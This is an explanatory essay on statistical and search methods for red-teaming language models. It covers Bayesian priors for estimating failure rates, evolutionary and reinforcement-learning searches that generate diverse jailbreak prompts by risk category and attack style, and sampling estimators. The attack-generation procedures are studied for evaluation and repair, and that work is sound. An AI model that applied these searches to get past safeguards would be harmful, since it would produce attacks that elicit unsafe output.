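### Where ProEval gets its prior

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2026) applies Bayesian quadrature to the evaluation of generative AI. The paper argues that evaluators waste effort when they start from an uninformative prior, because other models have usually answered the same questions already.

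The best-performing prior comes directly from the earlier models' results. The expected failure score for each question is the share of earlier models that failed it, and the covariance between two questions reflects whether the same models tended to fail both. For example, if four out of five earlier models failed a question, its expected failure score is 80%. If one of those four is the only model that passed a second question, the two questions will have a low or negative covariance. This method doesn't use the text of the questions.

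Learning from other models' results works to the extent that models fail in similar ways. Huang and colleagues found positive correlations between every pair of models they compared on two of their benchmarks, so questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others. To avoid learning from models that behave too differently, ProEval groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only those in the same group as the model under test. It gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three models.

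Under these formulas, a prompt that every earlier model passed has a prior mean of zero, zero variance, and zero covariance with every other prompt. The surrogate model therefore predicts a pass with certainty, and the acquisition rule assigns no value to checking. ProEval's estimation rule would never select such prompts, so red teaming with it could miss failures that are new to the latest model.

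When no earlier model has answered the questions, ProEval uses embeddings from an existing OpenAI model instead. It can also train a small neural network to adjust the embeddings so that the distances between them better match the pattern of past failures. Embeddings allow predictions for prompts that nobody has run before, but the priors based on them were much less reliable in the tests.

### Estimates from a 1% budget

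Huang and colleagues tested 16 language and vision models on nine datasets. They sampled 700 to 2,000 questions from each dataset and treated the failure rate over the whole sample as the true rate. In the main comparison, each method could check only 1% of the sample, or about 7 to 20 questions.

Five of the datasets test reasoning or knowledge, and the other four (ToxicChat, Jigsaw, DICES-350 and DIVE) concern safety. On the safety datasets, the tested model judged whether content was toxic or unsafe, and it counted as failing when it disagreed with the human label. None of the experiments therefore measured how often a model produces harmful content itself, although the mathematics would be the same.

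The table gives the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, in percentage points. "Old scores" means the prior built from other models' results. The figures for random sampling and random probes are averages over five runs. The figures for chosen probes each come from a single run, because the acquisition rule selects the same probes every time.

| Dataset | Content | Random sampling | Old scores, random probes | Old scores, chosen probes |
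|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | maths problems | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| SVAMP | maths problems | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| StrategyQA | yes-or-no reasoning | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| MMLU | professional law | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| GQA | questions about images | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ToxicChat | toxicity in AI chats | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Jigsaw | toxicity in online comments | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| DICES-350 | safety of AI conversations | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
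| DIVE | safety of generated images | 10.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Adding the prior lowers the average error by about four points, and using the acquisition rule to choose the probes lowers it by about one more. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern with classifiers. Choosing the probes still helped on seven of the nine datasets, and it helped a great deal on the law questions.

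In the paper's best-known result, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to come within one percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Flash's true failure rate on four of the datasets: Jigsaw, GSM8K, MMLU and GQA. The competitors were random sampling and two methods that use a surrogate model to choose questions and then correct for the uneven sampling.

With the prior from old scores, ProEval often needed only one or two questions to estimate the failure rate to within a point. One or two pass-or-fail verdicts can't determine an unknown rate that precisely, so the prior must have been nearly right already. Huang and colleagues count the smallest number of samples at which the error is one point or less. Bect and colleagues used a stricter measure, the number of simulations until the error stays within the margin. An estimate that was briefly right and then became wrong could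 do well on the first measure. A red team also can't see its own error, so it wouldn't know it could stop after two probes.

The paper includes a proof that the estimate is unbiased and has a bounded error, assuming the scores of the new model and the old ones all come from the same Gaussian process. The bound is informative only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of test questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet this condition by counting the many versions of a model saved during training as earlier models. Their experiments had 16 models and at least 700 questions, so the evidence for ProEval's accuracy comes from the measured errors, not the proof.

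Evaluators can also use old scores without relying on them this heavily. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) combine old scores with random selection in a way that keeps confidence intervals valid in large samples. They report needing up to five times fewer questions than uniform sampling for an interval of the same width, which is a smaller saving than the one above.

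### A separate rule for finding failures

The rule for estimating the aggregate is badly suited to collecting failures because it tends to select prompts that are representative of many others, and the model may handle most of those well. ProEval therefore has a separate rule for finding failures. Bayesian red teaming, an earlier method, also used Gaussian processes to search for failures.

The rule first keeps only the prompts that seem likely enough to fail. A prompt qualifies if

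predicted score + β × standard deviation ≥ λ,

where λ is the score that counts as a failure and β controls how readily uncertain prompts qualify. The rule then chooses the qualifying prompt with the largest variance. This steers the search away from close copies of known failures, because a probe reduces the variance of the prompts around it.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on reasoning questions from StrategyQA and GSM8K, not on any of the safety datasets, and again used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the tested model. When choosing from existing StrategyQA questions, the rule found failures in 48.0% of attempts, compared with 17.3% for random choice. On GSM8K, the figures were 30.0% and 7.0%.

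The failures were slightly less varied than with random choice. The diversity score combines how evenly the failures cover topics with how far apart they are in embedding space. On StrategyQA, it was 0.59 with random choice and 0.54 with the rule. The rule covered topics a little more evenly but chose questions with more similar wording or content.

ProEval can also have a language model write new questions, using likely failures as examples. The new questions often copy the subject of the examples, so a problem about counting apples leads to more of the same. The topic-guided version uses a bandit algorithm to pick a topic, favouring topics that have produced many failures but still trying those it has rarely tried. The language model must then write questions on that topic that are as difficult as the examples.

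With the unadjusted embeddings, topic guidance gave the following results on newly written questions:

| Method | StrategyQA: failures | StrategyQA: diversity | GSM8K: failures | GSM8K: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided writing | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Likely failures as examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| Likely failures as examples, plus topic guidance | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

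On StrategyQA, topic guidance raised diversity well above the 0.54 from choosing existing questions, but most of that increase came from writing new questions rather than from the guidance. It also greatly reduced failures, to below the number from unguided writing. Topic guidance did better with the adjusted embeddings, at 33.0% failures and a diversity of 0.73. The maths results are more convincing, because guided writing produced about four times as many failures as unguided writing with no loss of diversity.

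Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the new questions and the answers used for marking. Huang and colleagues checked 80 of these answers by hand and found that 90% were correct. In most of the remaining cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash had given the same wrong answer, so the marking missed a failure.

### When the results don't change the plan

The variance of a Gaussian process depends on the locations of the probes but not on their verdicts, which is why the earlier table shows the same standard deviations after a failure as after a pass. ProEval's estimation rule uses only variances and covariances, so with fixed settings it will choose the same sequence of probes whatever the responses are.

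*BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) notes that in this situation an experimenter can work out the best set of points in advance. A red team can therefore send all its probes at once, which saves a lot of time if each one is a long agent task or needs a human judge. It can also look for probes that work well together instead of using a greedy rule.

The drawback, in the words of Briol and colleagues, is that "surprising function values never cause a revision of a planned sampling schedule". In the three-prompt example, the rule sends the first four probes to the Welsh and Irish requests and the fifth to role-play. If the first two both fail, which the team thought had only a 7% chance, most testers would want to investigate further, but the rule assigns the remaining probes just as it would have after two passes.

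With the Beta distributions, by contrast, a failure in region A nearly doubled the value of another probe there. The Gaussian process doesn't capture this effect because its noise level is the same at every estimated failure rate.

A surrogate model designed for pass-or-fail data would let the results influence the choice of probes. Huang and colleagues rejected this option because the integral would no longer have an exact solution. They tried one approximate version, but its error was 16.5 points on StrategyQA, far worse than random sampling, and 5.2 points on SVAMP. They say more work is needed to draw conclusions about such models.

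Kanagawa and Hennig (2019), in *Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods*, report a known result that choosing points in response to earlier results brings no benefit if the set of functions considered possible is symmetric and convex. A set is symmetric if it also contains the negative of every function in it. Failure rates can't be negative, so the set of possible failure-rate functions isn't symmetric, and adaptation may help. One way to build in this restriction is to model the square root or logarithm of the function as a Gaussian process. The acquisition rule then favours places where the function seems to be large, which for a red team would mean probing more where failures have already turned up.

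A simpler remedy is to re-estimate the kernel's settings as results arrive. Bect and colleagues did this every ten simulations in their test problem, although their rule already responded to results because it depended on which side of a threshold each output fell. A red team could send its probes in batches and re-estimate the settings between batches, which would keep most of the convenience of running probes in parallel and still let unexpected failures influence the next batch.

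If the settings stay fixed, surprising results don't change the reported margin of error either. After the first two probes in the example, the standard deviation of the aggregate is 11.9 points whether both failed or both passed. *A Locally Adaptive Bayesian Cubature Method* (2019) calls this behaviour unsatisfactory because the stated variance can be arbitrarily small while the actual error is arbitrarily large. A team could see far more failures than its prior predicted and still report the margin of error it calculated before sending any probes.

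## The case for searching for many different failures

In the chatbot example, none of the first 224 probes went to region B, the less common languages, because the prior was overconfident. The true failure rate there is 20%. A tester who tried a few prompts in every region would probably have noticed the problem. Ten probes in region B, for example, have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one failure.

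Diversity-seeking search rewards failures for differing from the ones already found. This suits developers who want to repair a model, because they usually train it on prompts that caused failures, paired with better responses. Fifty rewordings of one request probably add little to that training beyond what the first few add. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) gives the example of a model that can be led into advising on crime. Explaining how to hijack a car and explaining how to launder money are different failures, and a model that refuses to do one may still do the other.

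Also, nobody has a complete list of regions. A surrogate model can only score the probes it is given, and most of the methods described so far choose from a fixed set. A search that generates its own prompts can find failures that nobody thought to list.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

The best-known method of this kind is *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015. MAP-Elites divides the possible solutions into a grid, called the *archive*, and looks for the best one in each cell, while most optimisers look for a single best solution.

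In the main experiments, the grid had ten risk categories, such as self-harm or fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells held one prompt. A language model wrote the first prompts from the list of risk categories, and the search then repeated these steps:

1. Pick a prompt at random from the archive as the parent. Pick a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
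2. Have a language model rewrite the parent to fit the new cell, changing first the risk category and then the attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. Send the new prompt to the model under test.
5. Have a judge model compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt received. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful response. If the cell is empty, the new prompt takes it.

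Suppose the parent uses role-play to ask for help planning a crime, and the chosen cell combines fraud with misspelling. The rewritten prompt asks about fraud and contains misspelt words. If it draws a worse response than the cell's current prompt, it replaces that prompt and can become a parent itself.

The method relies on this reuse because a trick that works for one kind of harm often works for another after small changes. The search was less successful when Samvelyan and colleagues had it write every prompt from scratch, or rewrite prompts only within their own cells. They also used the method to find trivia questions that a model gets wrong. Reusing earlier questions filled 97% of that grid, compared with 90% without reuse.

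The judge compares pairs of responses because a numerical score has a maximum. Once a prompt reaches that maximum, a better prompt can't score higher, so the search can't tell them apart.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe responses from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages are not failure rates in the sense used here, because the search discarded the less successful prompts.

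The third step was important for keeping the prompts varied. Without it, success against Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but the average overlap in wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the search reused a few strong prompts in many cells with little change. A search can therefore fill a hundred cells with different labels without finding a hundred different failures.

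### What the failures were worth for repair

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether the prompts were useful for training. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B and got 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs and tested it on the other 300. The share of those 300 that succeeded fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on tests of maths and general knowledge fell by less than a percentage point. The training also blocked attacks by a different method, which had succeeded 14% of the time.

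A new search against the repaired model produced an archive in which 39% of the prompts succeeded. The 300 test prompts were a fairly easy test because they came from the same method as the training prompts and were aimed at the same unrepaired model. A developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was almost solved.

The experiment shows that training on these prompts helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from their variety. Measuring this would require a comparison with a model trained on the same number of less varied prompts.

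### Larger archives and trained attackers

Rainbow Teaming returns at most one prompt per grid cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit by letting each cell hold many prompts. A judge model scores each response separately, and the search keeps every prompt whose response the judge gives more than a 60% probability of being unsafe. Against the model Ministral 8B, this produced an average of 10,418 unique prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

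The hundredfold increase comes largely from the new storage rule. Dang and colleagues report that diversity stayed about the same, but they measured it on only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, because comparing all the prompts would have taken too much computation. So it is unclear how many different failures the 10,418 prompts represent. The evidence that the search got better at finding strong attacks is more convincing. On one set of starting prompts, 95.6% of the cells' best prompts succeeded against Ministral 8B, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming.

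In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to write the attacks. Their grid had 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. Four attacker models each specialised in some of the styles. At each step, an attacker received a category and a style and wrote a prompt to match. It earned little for a harmful response in the wrong category, because its reward was the product of three probabilities: that the response was unsafe, that it fell in the requested category, and that the prompt was in the requested style.

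They report *coverage*, the share of cells that contain any prompt, and the *QD-Score*, the sum of the unsafe-response scores of the best prompt in each cell. The maximum QD-Score here is 154. One of the methods they compared, GFlowNets, trains a single attacker to produce many kinds of prompt in proportion to their reward, instead of only the most rewarding kind.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: coverage | QD-Score | Gemma 2 9B: coverage | QD-Score | Qwen 2.5 7B: coverage | QD-Score |
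|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32 | 66% | 53 | 46% | 60 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 80 | 75% | 77 | 80% | 101 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 102 | 98% | 94 | 98% | 130 |

The comparison with GFlowNets is more informative than the one with Rainbow Teaming, because GFlowNets and the new method started from the same improved set of prompts, while Rainbow Teaming started from a weaker set. The new method also had an advantage because its reward used the same grid as the test. To check that it hadn't just learned one judge's quirks, Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the attack styles. The method's QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10% but stayed the highest. A different list of categories and styles could still change the results, which they leave to future work.

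A filled cell doesn't always contain a reliable attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, a QD-Score of 102 across about 148 filled cells is an average of 0.69 per cell.

### Searching without a fixed grid

All these grids depend on someone listing the categories first, which weakens the argument that diversity-seeking search can work without knowing the kinds of failure in advance. In a November 2026 preprint, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell study a search that forms its own groups. It sorts similar prompts into "species" as it runs and uses these to choose the parents of new prompts, so that one successful family of prompts is less likely to crowd out the rest.

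The results depend on what counts as similar. Shelar and Desell tested two measures, one that compared the prompts' embeddings and one that used a language model to estimate whether each prompt implied the other. They combined each measure with two ways of forming species. The first compared a prompt with the best member of the species. The second linked prompts through chains of close neighbours, which can put two unrelated prompts in the same species if enough intermediate prompts connect them. When they sorted 3,139 existing prompts by chaining, 81% of the grouped prompts were off-topic for their species using implication, compared with 1.7% using embeddings.

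They then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. The table shows the typical run. The score is a moderation model's average rating of the responses to the 50 best prompts, where 1 is the most harmful.

| Similarity | Grouping | Species at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Best member | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Best member | 60.5 | 0.63 |
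| Implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

Chaining looks better, but the runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The two versions that scored 0.80 also found quite different things. The 21 species with the most harmful responses covered 20 topics with embeddings, while about half of the 70 ungrouped prompts at the same level with implication descended from a single starting prompt.

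The best prompts became less varied over time in every version. Having more species didn't reliably prevent this, so the number of species isn't reliable evidence that a search is covering new ground.

### Why rewarding difference may not be enough

A search for varied failures can only reward differences it can measure. One common measure compares the prompts' wording, and another takes the distance between their embeddings. An attacker can score well on both by finding new ways to make much the same request.

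Attackers trained only to succeed tend to repeat nearly identical attacks. Beutel and colleagues ran into this problem when training attackers with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Giving the attacker a wide range of goals increased diversity by the usual measures, but when they read the results, they found that it often relied on a small set of tactics. They therefore had it make several attempts in a row and rewarded it for using styles or tactics it hadn't used in earlier attempts.

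*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in two methods designed for diversity. One added a reward for novel embeddings, and the other used GFlowNets. Both produced prompts with fairly distant embeddings, but most of the prompts fell into a few harm categories. In the paper's examples, the GFlowNets attacker repeatedly asks for private information about where people live. Once an attacker has found an easy way to earn its reward, it gains little from searching for a harder one.

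Their solution is to train the model under test, at regular intervals during the search, to refuse all the successful prompts found so far. They also reset the attacker to its original state and clear its memory of past attacks. The old failures no longer earn much reward, so the attacker has to find others. At the end, they combine the prompts from all the rounds. In their experiments, the variety of prompts levelled off after about five rounds.

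To compare *Active Attacks* (ICML 2026) with ordinary GFlowNets, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a model to refuse each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. The GFlowNets prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts, while the Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNets prompts. Both methods sent the same number of prompts during the search, but the added training in Active Attacks increased computing time by about 6%.

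Training a model to refuse one set of prompts, then testing it on another, gives better evidence of whether the sets exploit different weaknesses than any measure of distance between the prompts. If the training also stops the second set, the two sets were probably exploiting the same weaknesses. If the second set still works, it contains something new.

The approach requires the ability to retrain the model, which outside testers usually lack. Attacking a smaller model instead may produce good enough training data. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then used them to train Llama 3.3 70B. The trained model resisted 99.3% of attacks from a mix of methods, compared with 70.5% when it was trained on prompts from ordinary GFlowNets.

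The later rounds also complicate measuring failure rates, because they attack a model that the earlier rounds have changed. Their results show which weaknesses remained after partial repair. The team would have to run the prompts on the original model to find out whether they work there too.

### A Bayesian search for failures

Diversity-seeking search can also use Bayesian statistics. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a Gaussian process to predict how harmful the response to each prompt would be, then chose prompts by how likely each was to add new failures to the collection.

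The judge in this method gives each response a score f between −1 and 1, and anything above 0 is a failure. The value of a prompt x is

value(x) = f(x) − λ × overlap(x),

where the overlap measures how much wording the collection of failures would have in common if it included x, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method adjusts λ during the search to keep the collection varied enough. It then scores each prompt by its *expected improvement*:

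expected improvement(x) = average of max(value(x) − best value so far, 0).

The average is over the scores that are possible under the Gaussian process. Lee and colleagues treat any earlier score above 0 as 0 when they set the best value so far, so a new failure doesn't have to be worse than the old ones to count as an improvement.

Suppose, leaving aside the penalty, that the value to beat is 0. The Gaussian process predicts a score of −0.1 for one prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −0.3 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first is predicted to be closer to failing, but its expected improvement is only 0.008, compared with 0.084 for the second, because the second has a better chance of scoring well above 0. Uncertainty raises expected improvement only because the prompt might turn out to be a failure, whereas expected information gain also includes the value of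 learning that a suspicious prompt is harmless.

In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries to BlenderBot 3B, an early open chatbot. On a pool of a million machine-written messages, the results were:

| Method | Share that failed | Failures found | Overlap in wording (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 0.8% | about 160 | 51.6 |
| Bayesian choice from the pool | 10.3% | about 2,060 | 50.8 |
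| Bayesian choice and editing | 39.1% | about 7,820 | 48.6 |

The third method replaced some of the words in the messages it chose, using a second Gaussian process to predict which edits would work. Most of the gain came from these edits, which supports looking beyond a fixed list of probes. But the edited messages differed from the originals by only a few words, so the search still stayed close to the original list.

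Simply sending the 20,000 messages that a classifier rated most offensive, without learning from the responses, sometimes worked better than using the Gaussian process. On this pool, 7.8% of those messages caused failures. On another pool, 41.5% did, compared with 11.4% of the messages the Gaussian process chose. When Lee and colleagues also gave the Gaussian process the classifier's ratings, its rate rose to 52.5%. A team with a useful, easily computed signal should therefore include it in the surrogate model before trying a more elaborate acquisition rule.

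### Three ways to score the same probe

Each rule can select a different probe to run next. Suppose the chatbot's team is considering three probes. The first rewords an encoded request from a narrow group on which the chatbot nearly always fails. The second is an ordinary request in an untried format, which the team expects to be harmless. The third is a type of role-play request that the team knows little about. Novelty here is 1 minus the similarity to the closest known failure.

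| Probe | Belief about its failure rate | Novelty | Predicted chance of failure | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reworded encoded request | Beta(45,5) | 0.05 | 90% | 0.014 bits |
| 2: ordinary request, new format | Beta(1,99) | 0.90 | 1% | 0.006 bits |
| 3: unfamiliar role-play | Beta(2,2) | 0.60 | 50% | 0.158 bits |

A team would run probe 1 if it were searching for likely failures, probe 2 if it were searching only for novelty, and probe 3 if it wanted to learn about the failure rates.

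A simplified version of the rule that Lee and colleagues use scores each probe by its predicted chance of failure minus λ times its similarity. It picks probe 1 when λ is below about 0.7 and probe 2 when λ is above about 1.6. In between, it picks probe 3, as expected information gain does, but for a different reason. The team would learn as much about the failure rate from a pass on probe 3 as from a failure, but a pass is of no use to someone collecting failures.

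MAP-Elites makes no prediction about any of the three. It picks a cell, has a language model write a prompt for that cell, and evaluates the prompt only after running it. This protects it from a bad surrogate model, but it may use many queries on prompts that a good surrogate would have ruled out.

### The trade-off between success, variety and realism

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured what a search gives up when it aims for variety. They asked a language model to write attacks on Llama 3.1 8B in each of 14 categories of harm. An attack counted as successful only if all five responses to it were unsafe. They used three main measures:

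- *Coverage* is the share of categories in which more than 10% of the attacks succeeded, after removing near-copies.
- *Diversity* is the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful attacks in a category.
- *Fidelity* compares the attacks with real user prompts. A small language model trained on real prompts measures how surprising each text is, and the score divides the figure for real prompts by the figure for the attacks. A score of 1 would mean that the attacks were no more surprising than real prompts.

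They then trained the attacking model in several ways. They removed near-duplicates from its training examples to increase variety. They also added pairs of successful attacks and trained the model to prefer the attack in each pair that read more like a real user's prompt, to make its attacks more realistic.

| Attacking model | Categories covered, of 14 | Average success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
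| No training | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| No training, told to avoid a topic already used | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained for success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and variety | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and realism | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone made the attacks less varied and less realistic than those of the untrained model. But removing near-duplicates almost doubled the number of topics and lowered success by less than four points. The model trained for all three goals also did better than the untrained one on every measure, so improving the search doesn't necessarily mean giving up one goal for another.

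These figures come from far more responses than most red teams could collect from an expensive model. With 20,000 prompts per category and five responses to each, one full test takes 1.4 million responses. That is practical with a small open model, but it would not be with an agent that works for an hour on each task.

Attacks still worked after Hu and colleagues trained the tested model to refuse the prompts that had succeeded. They did this twice, retraining the attacker each time. The average success rate fell from 48.4% to 42.1% and then to 39.4%, while the number of topics fell only from 321 to 306. A developer could keep finding new training material this way for some time.

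Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the goal according to the task: coverage for discovering risks, diversity for safety training, and fidelity for estimating how often a product would break the rules in real use. Fidelity is the hardest for a search to achieve. Even the most realistic attacks scored 0.553, meaning they were nearly twice as surprising as real prompts. A prompt can also read exactly like a user's message without showing how many users send similar messages.

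## The case for random sampling with known probabilities

Survey statisticians can estimate how common something is without knowing where to look for it. They draw a random sample, record each member's chance of selection, and use those chances to correct the result. A red team can do the same with a pool of prompts. If every prompt has a known chance of selection above zero, the team can get an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate. Using a poor surrogate model to set those chances makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

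*Unbiased* means the estimates would average to the true rate if the team repeated the whole procedure many times. Any single estimate can still be far off.

### Counting each verdict by its chance of selection

A prompt with a one-in-ten chance of selection will turn up in a tenth of all samples, so it should count ten times when it does. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, and the resulting formula is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

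estimate = (1/N) × sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the prompts probed,

where N is the size of the pool, πᵢ is the chance of selecting prompt i, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Prompt i adds yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds exactly yᵢ. The argument works whether the chances came from a careful model or a hunch.

When a team draws n probes at random from a region with usage weight w, each probe represents a share w/n of all use. Suppose the chatbot's team sends 80 probes to region A, 5 to B, 11 to C and 4 to D, and sees one failure in A, one in B, two in C and two in D. The estimate is

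0.90 × 1/80 + 0.06 × 1/5 + 0.03 × 2/11 + 0.01 × 2/4 = 3.4%.

The raw share of failures is 6% because the team probed C and D more heavily than people use them. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) stresses that the usage weights define what the team is estimating, while the sampling probabilities only determine where it collects data. The team can therefore change the sampling probabilities freely without changing what it is estimating.

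### Neyman allocation for 100 probes

The team still has to decide how many probes each region should get. If a region has a failure rate of p, a single verdict has a standard deviation of s = √(p(1−p)). With n probes per region, the variance of the estimated aggregate is

w₁²s₁²/n₁ + w₂²s₂²/n₂ + … + wₘ²sₘ²/nₘ.

One more probe in a region lowers that region's term by w²s²/[n(n+1)]. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that always choosing the region with the largest drop gives the best allocation for any budget, so looking further ahead would not help. The drops are roughly equal when ws/n is the same in every region, so the number of probes should be proportional to ws, the usage weight times the standard deviation. This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. The Bayesian rule for the aggregate also approaches it with enough probes. If costs differ, Hait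 divides ws by the square root of the cost of a probe, so a region where probes cost four times as much gets half as many as it otherwise would.

For the chatbot's true failure rates, ws is 0.0895 for A, 0.024 for B, 0.012 for C and 0.005 for D. The team doesn't know these rates, but it can use the means of its priors instead. The table compares both allocations with two simpler ones. All the standard errors are calculated from the true rates.

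| Plan for 100 probes | A | B | C | D | Standard error of the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, true rates | 69 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 1.31 points |
| Neyman, prior means | 80 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 1.53 points |
| Proportional to use | 90 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1.61 points |
| Equal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.87 points |

All four plans give unbiased estimates of the true 3.20%. The wrong prior for B adds about 0.2 percentage points to the standard error, but the plan based on the priors is still better here than one that ignores them. Even the best plan is imprecise, with a standard error of about 40% of the rate.

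Region B gets five probes here, although it got none of the first 224 when the team chose probes by the expected fall in variance. That rule treated the Beta(1,99) prior as a hundred observations, so B would have received its first probe only after about 1,700 probes elsewhere. Neyman allocation uses the same prior's 1% mean but counts only real probes as data. At B's true failure rate of 20%, five probes have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of producing at least one failure.

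Until the Bayesian team probes B, it assumes a failure rate of 1% there, which makes its aggregate estimate about 1.1 points too low on average. More probes in the other regions won't fix this.

### Choosing individual prompts with LURE

Regions are a coarse way to use a surrogate model, because all the prompts in a region have the same chance of selection. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced a method of the same name that gives each prompt its own chance. The surrogate predicts how badly the tested model will do on each prompt in the pool, and the team draws the next prompt at random, favouring prompts where the predicted performance is worse. The team can update the surrogate after each result.

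The weights are harder to work out here because the chances change from draw to draw and the team never draws the same prompt twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solve this problem with the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE. For M probes from a pool of N prompts,

estimate = (1/M) × (v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + … + v_M y_M),

v_m = 1 + [(N−M)/(N−m)] × [1/((N−m+1) × q_m) − 1],

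where q_m is the chance that the m-th draw would pick the prompt it did. Just before that draw, N−m+1 prompts remain. If they all have the same chance, q_m is 1/(N−m+1) and the weight is 1. A prompt with a better-than-even chance gets a weight below 1, and a prompt with a worse chance gets a weight above 1. The fraction (N−M)/(N−m) brings the weights closer to 1 as the budget covers more of the pool. If the team probes every prompt, all the weights are exactly 1.

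Suppose the pool has four prompts and the team can run only two probes. One prompt fails, so the true failure rate is 25%. The surrogate correctly assigns the highest risk to that prompt and gives it a 70% chance of being drawn first, with 10% for each of the others. For the second draw, the team scales up the remaining prompts' chances so that they add to 100%.

If the first draw picks the failing prompt, its weight is 1 + (2/3) × [1/(4 × 0.7) − 1] = 0.571, and the estimate is 0.571/2, or 28.6%. If the first draw picks another prompt, the failing one has a 7/9 chance of being picked second, which would give it a weight of 1/(3 × 7/9) = 0.429.

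| When the team draws the failing prompt | Probability | Raw share of failures | LURE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.0% | 50% | 28.6% |
| Second | 23.3% | 50% | 21.4% |
| Never | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 46.7% | 25.0% |

The raw share is nearly twice the true rate on average, while LURE's estimate equals the true rate on average. LURE's standard deviation is 7 points, compared with 25 points for ordinary random sampling, which gives every prompt an equal chance.

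### Small surrogates for large models

Updating a surrogate after every verdict takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is itself a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used much less by showing a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and then leaving it unchanged for the rest of the test. They used this fixed surrogate to choose questions for Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models, all now old, on tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment or detecting hate speech.

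Active testing typically reduced the error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling, with a median reduction of 32% across the main experiments. These figures appear to refer to squared error. If so, random sampling would need about 50% more labels to match the median reduction. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the 8- to 65-fold saving that Huang and colleagues reported for ProEval.

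The surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked well for choosing questions for the 70-billion-parameter version. The method also worked when Berrada and colleagues chose questions using only the surrogate, without first running the tested model on the whole pool. A red team would need to choose questions this way, since running the tested model is one of its main costs.

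The largest failure came on a set of film-review sentences, where the 70-billion-parameter surrogate poorly guided the evaluation of a model of the same size. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 sentences with the highest losses had wrong labels. Removing the sentences with high losses solved the problem. Active testing looks for cases where a prediction and a label are likely to disagree, so it can spend much of the budget on labelling mistakes. A red team with an unreliable judge could have the same problem, and weighting doesn't correct wrong verdicts.

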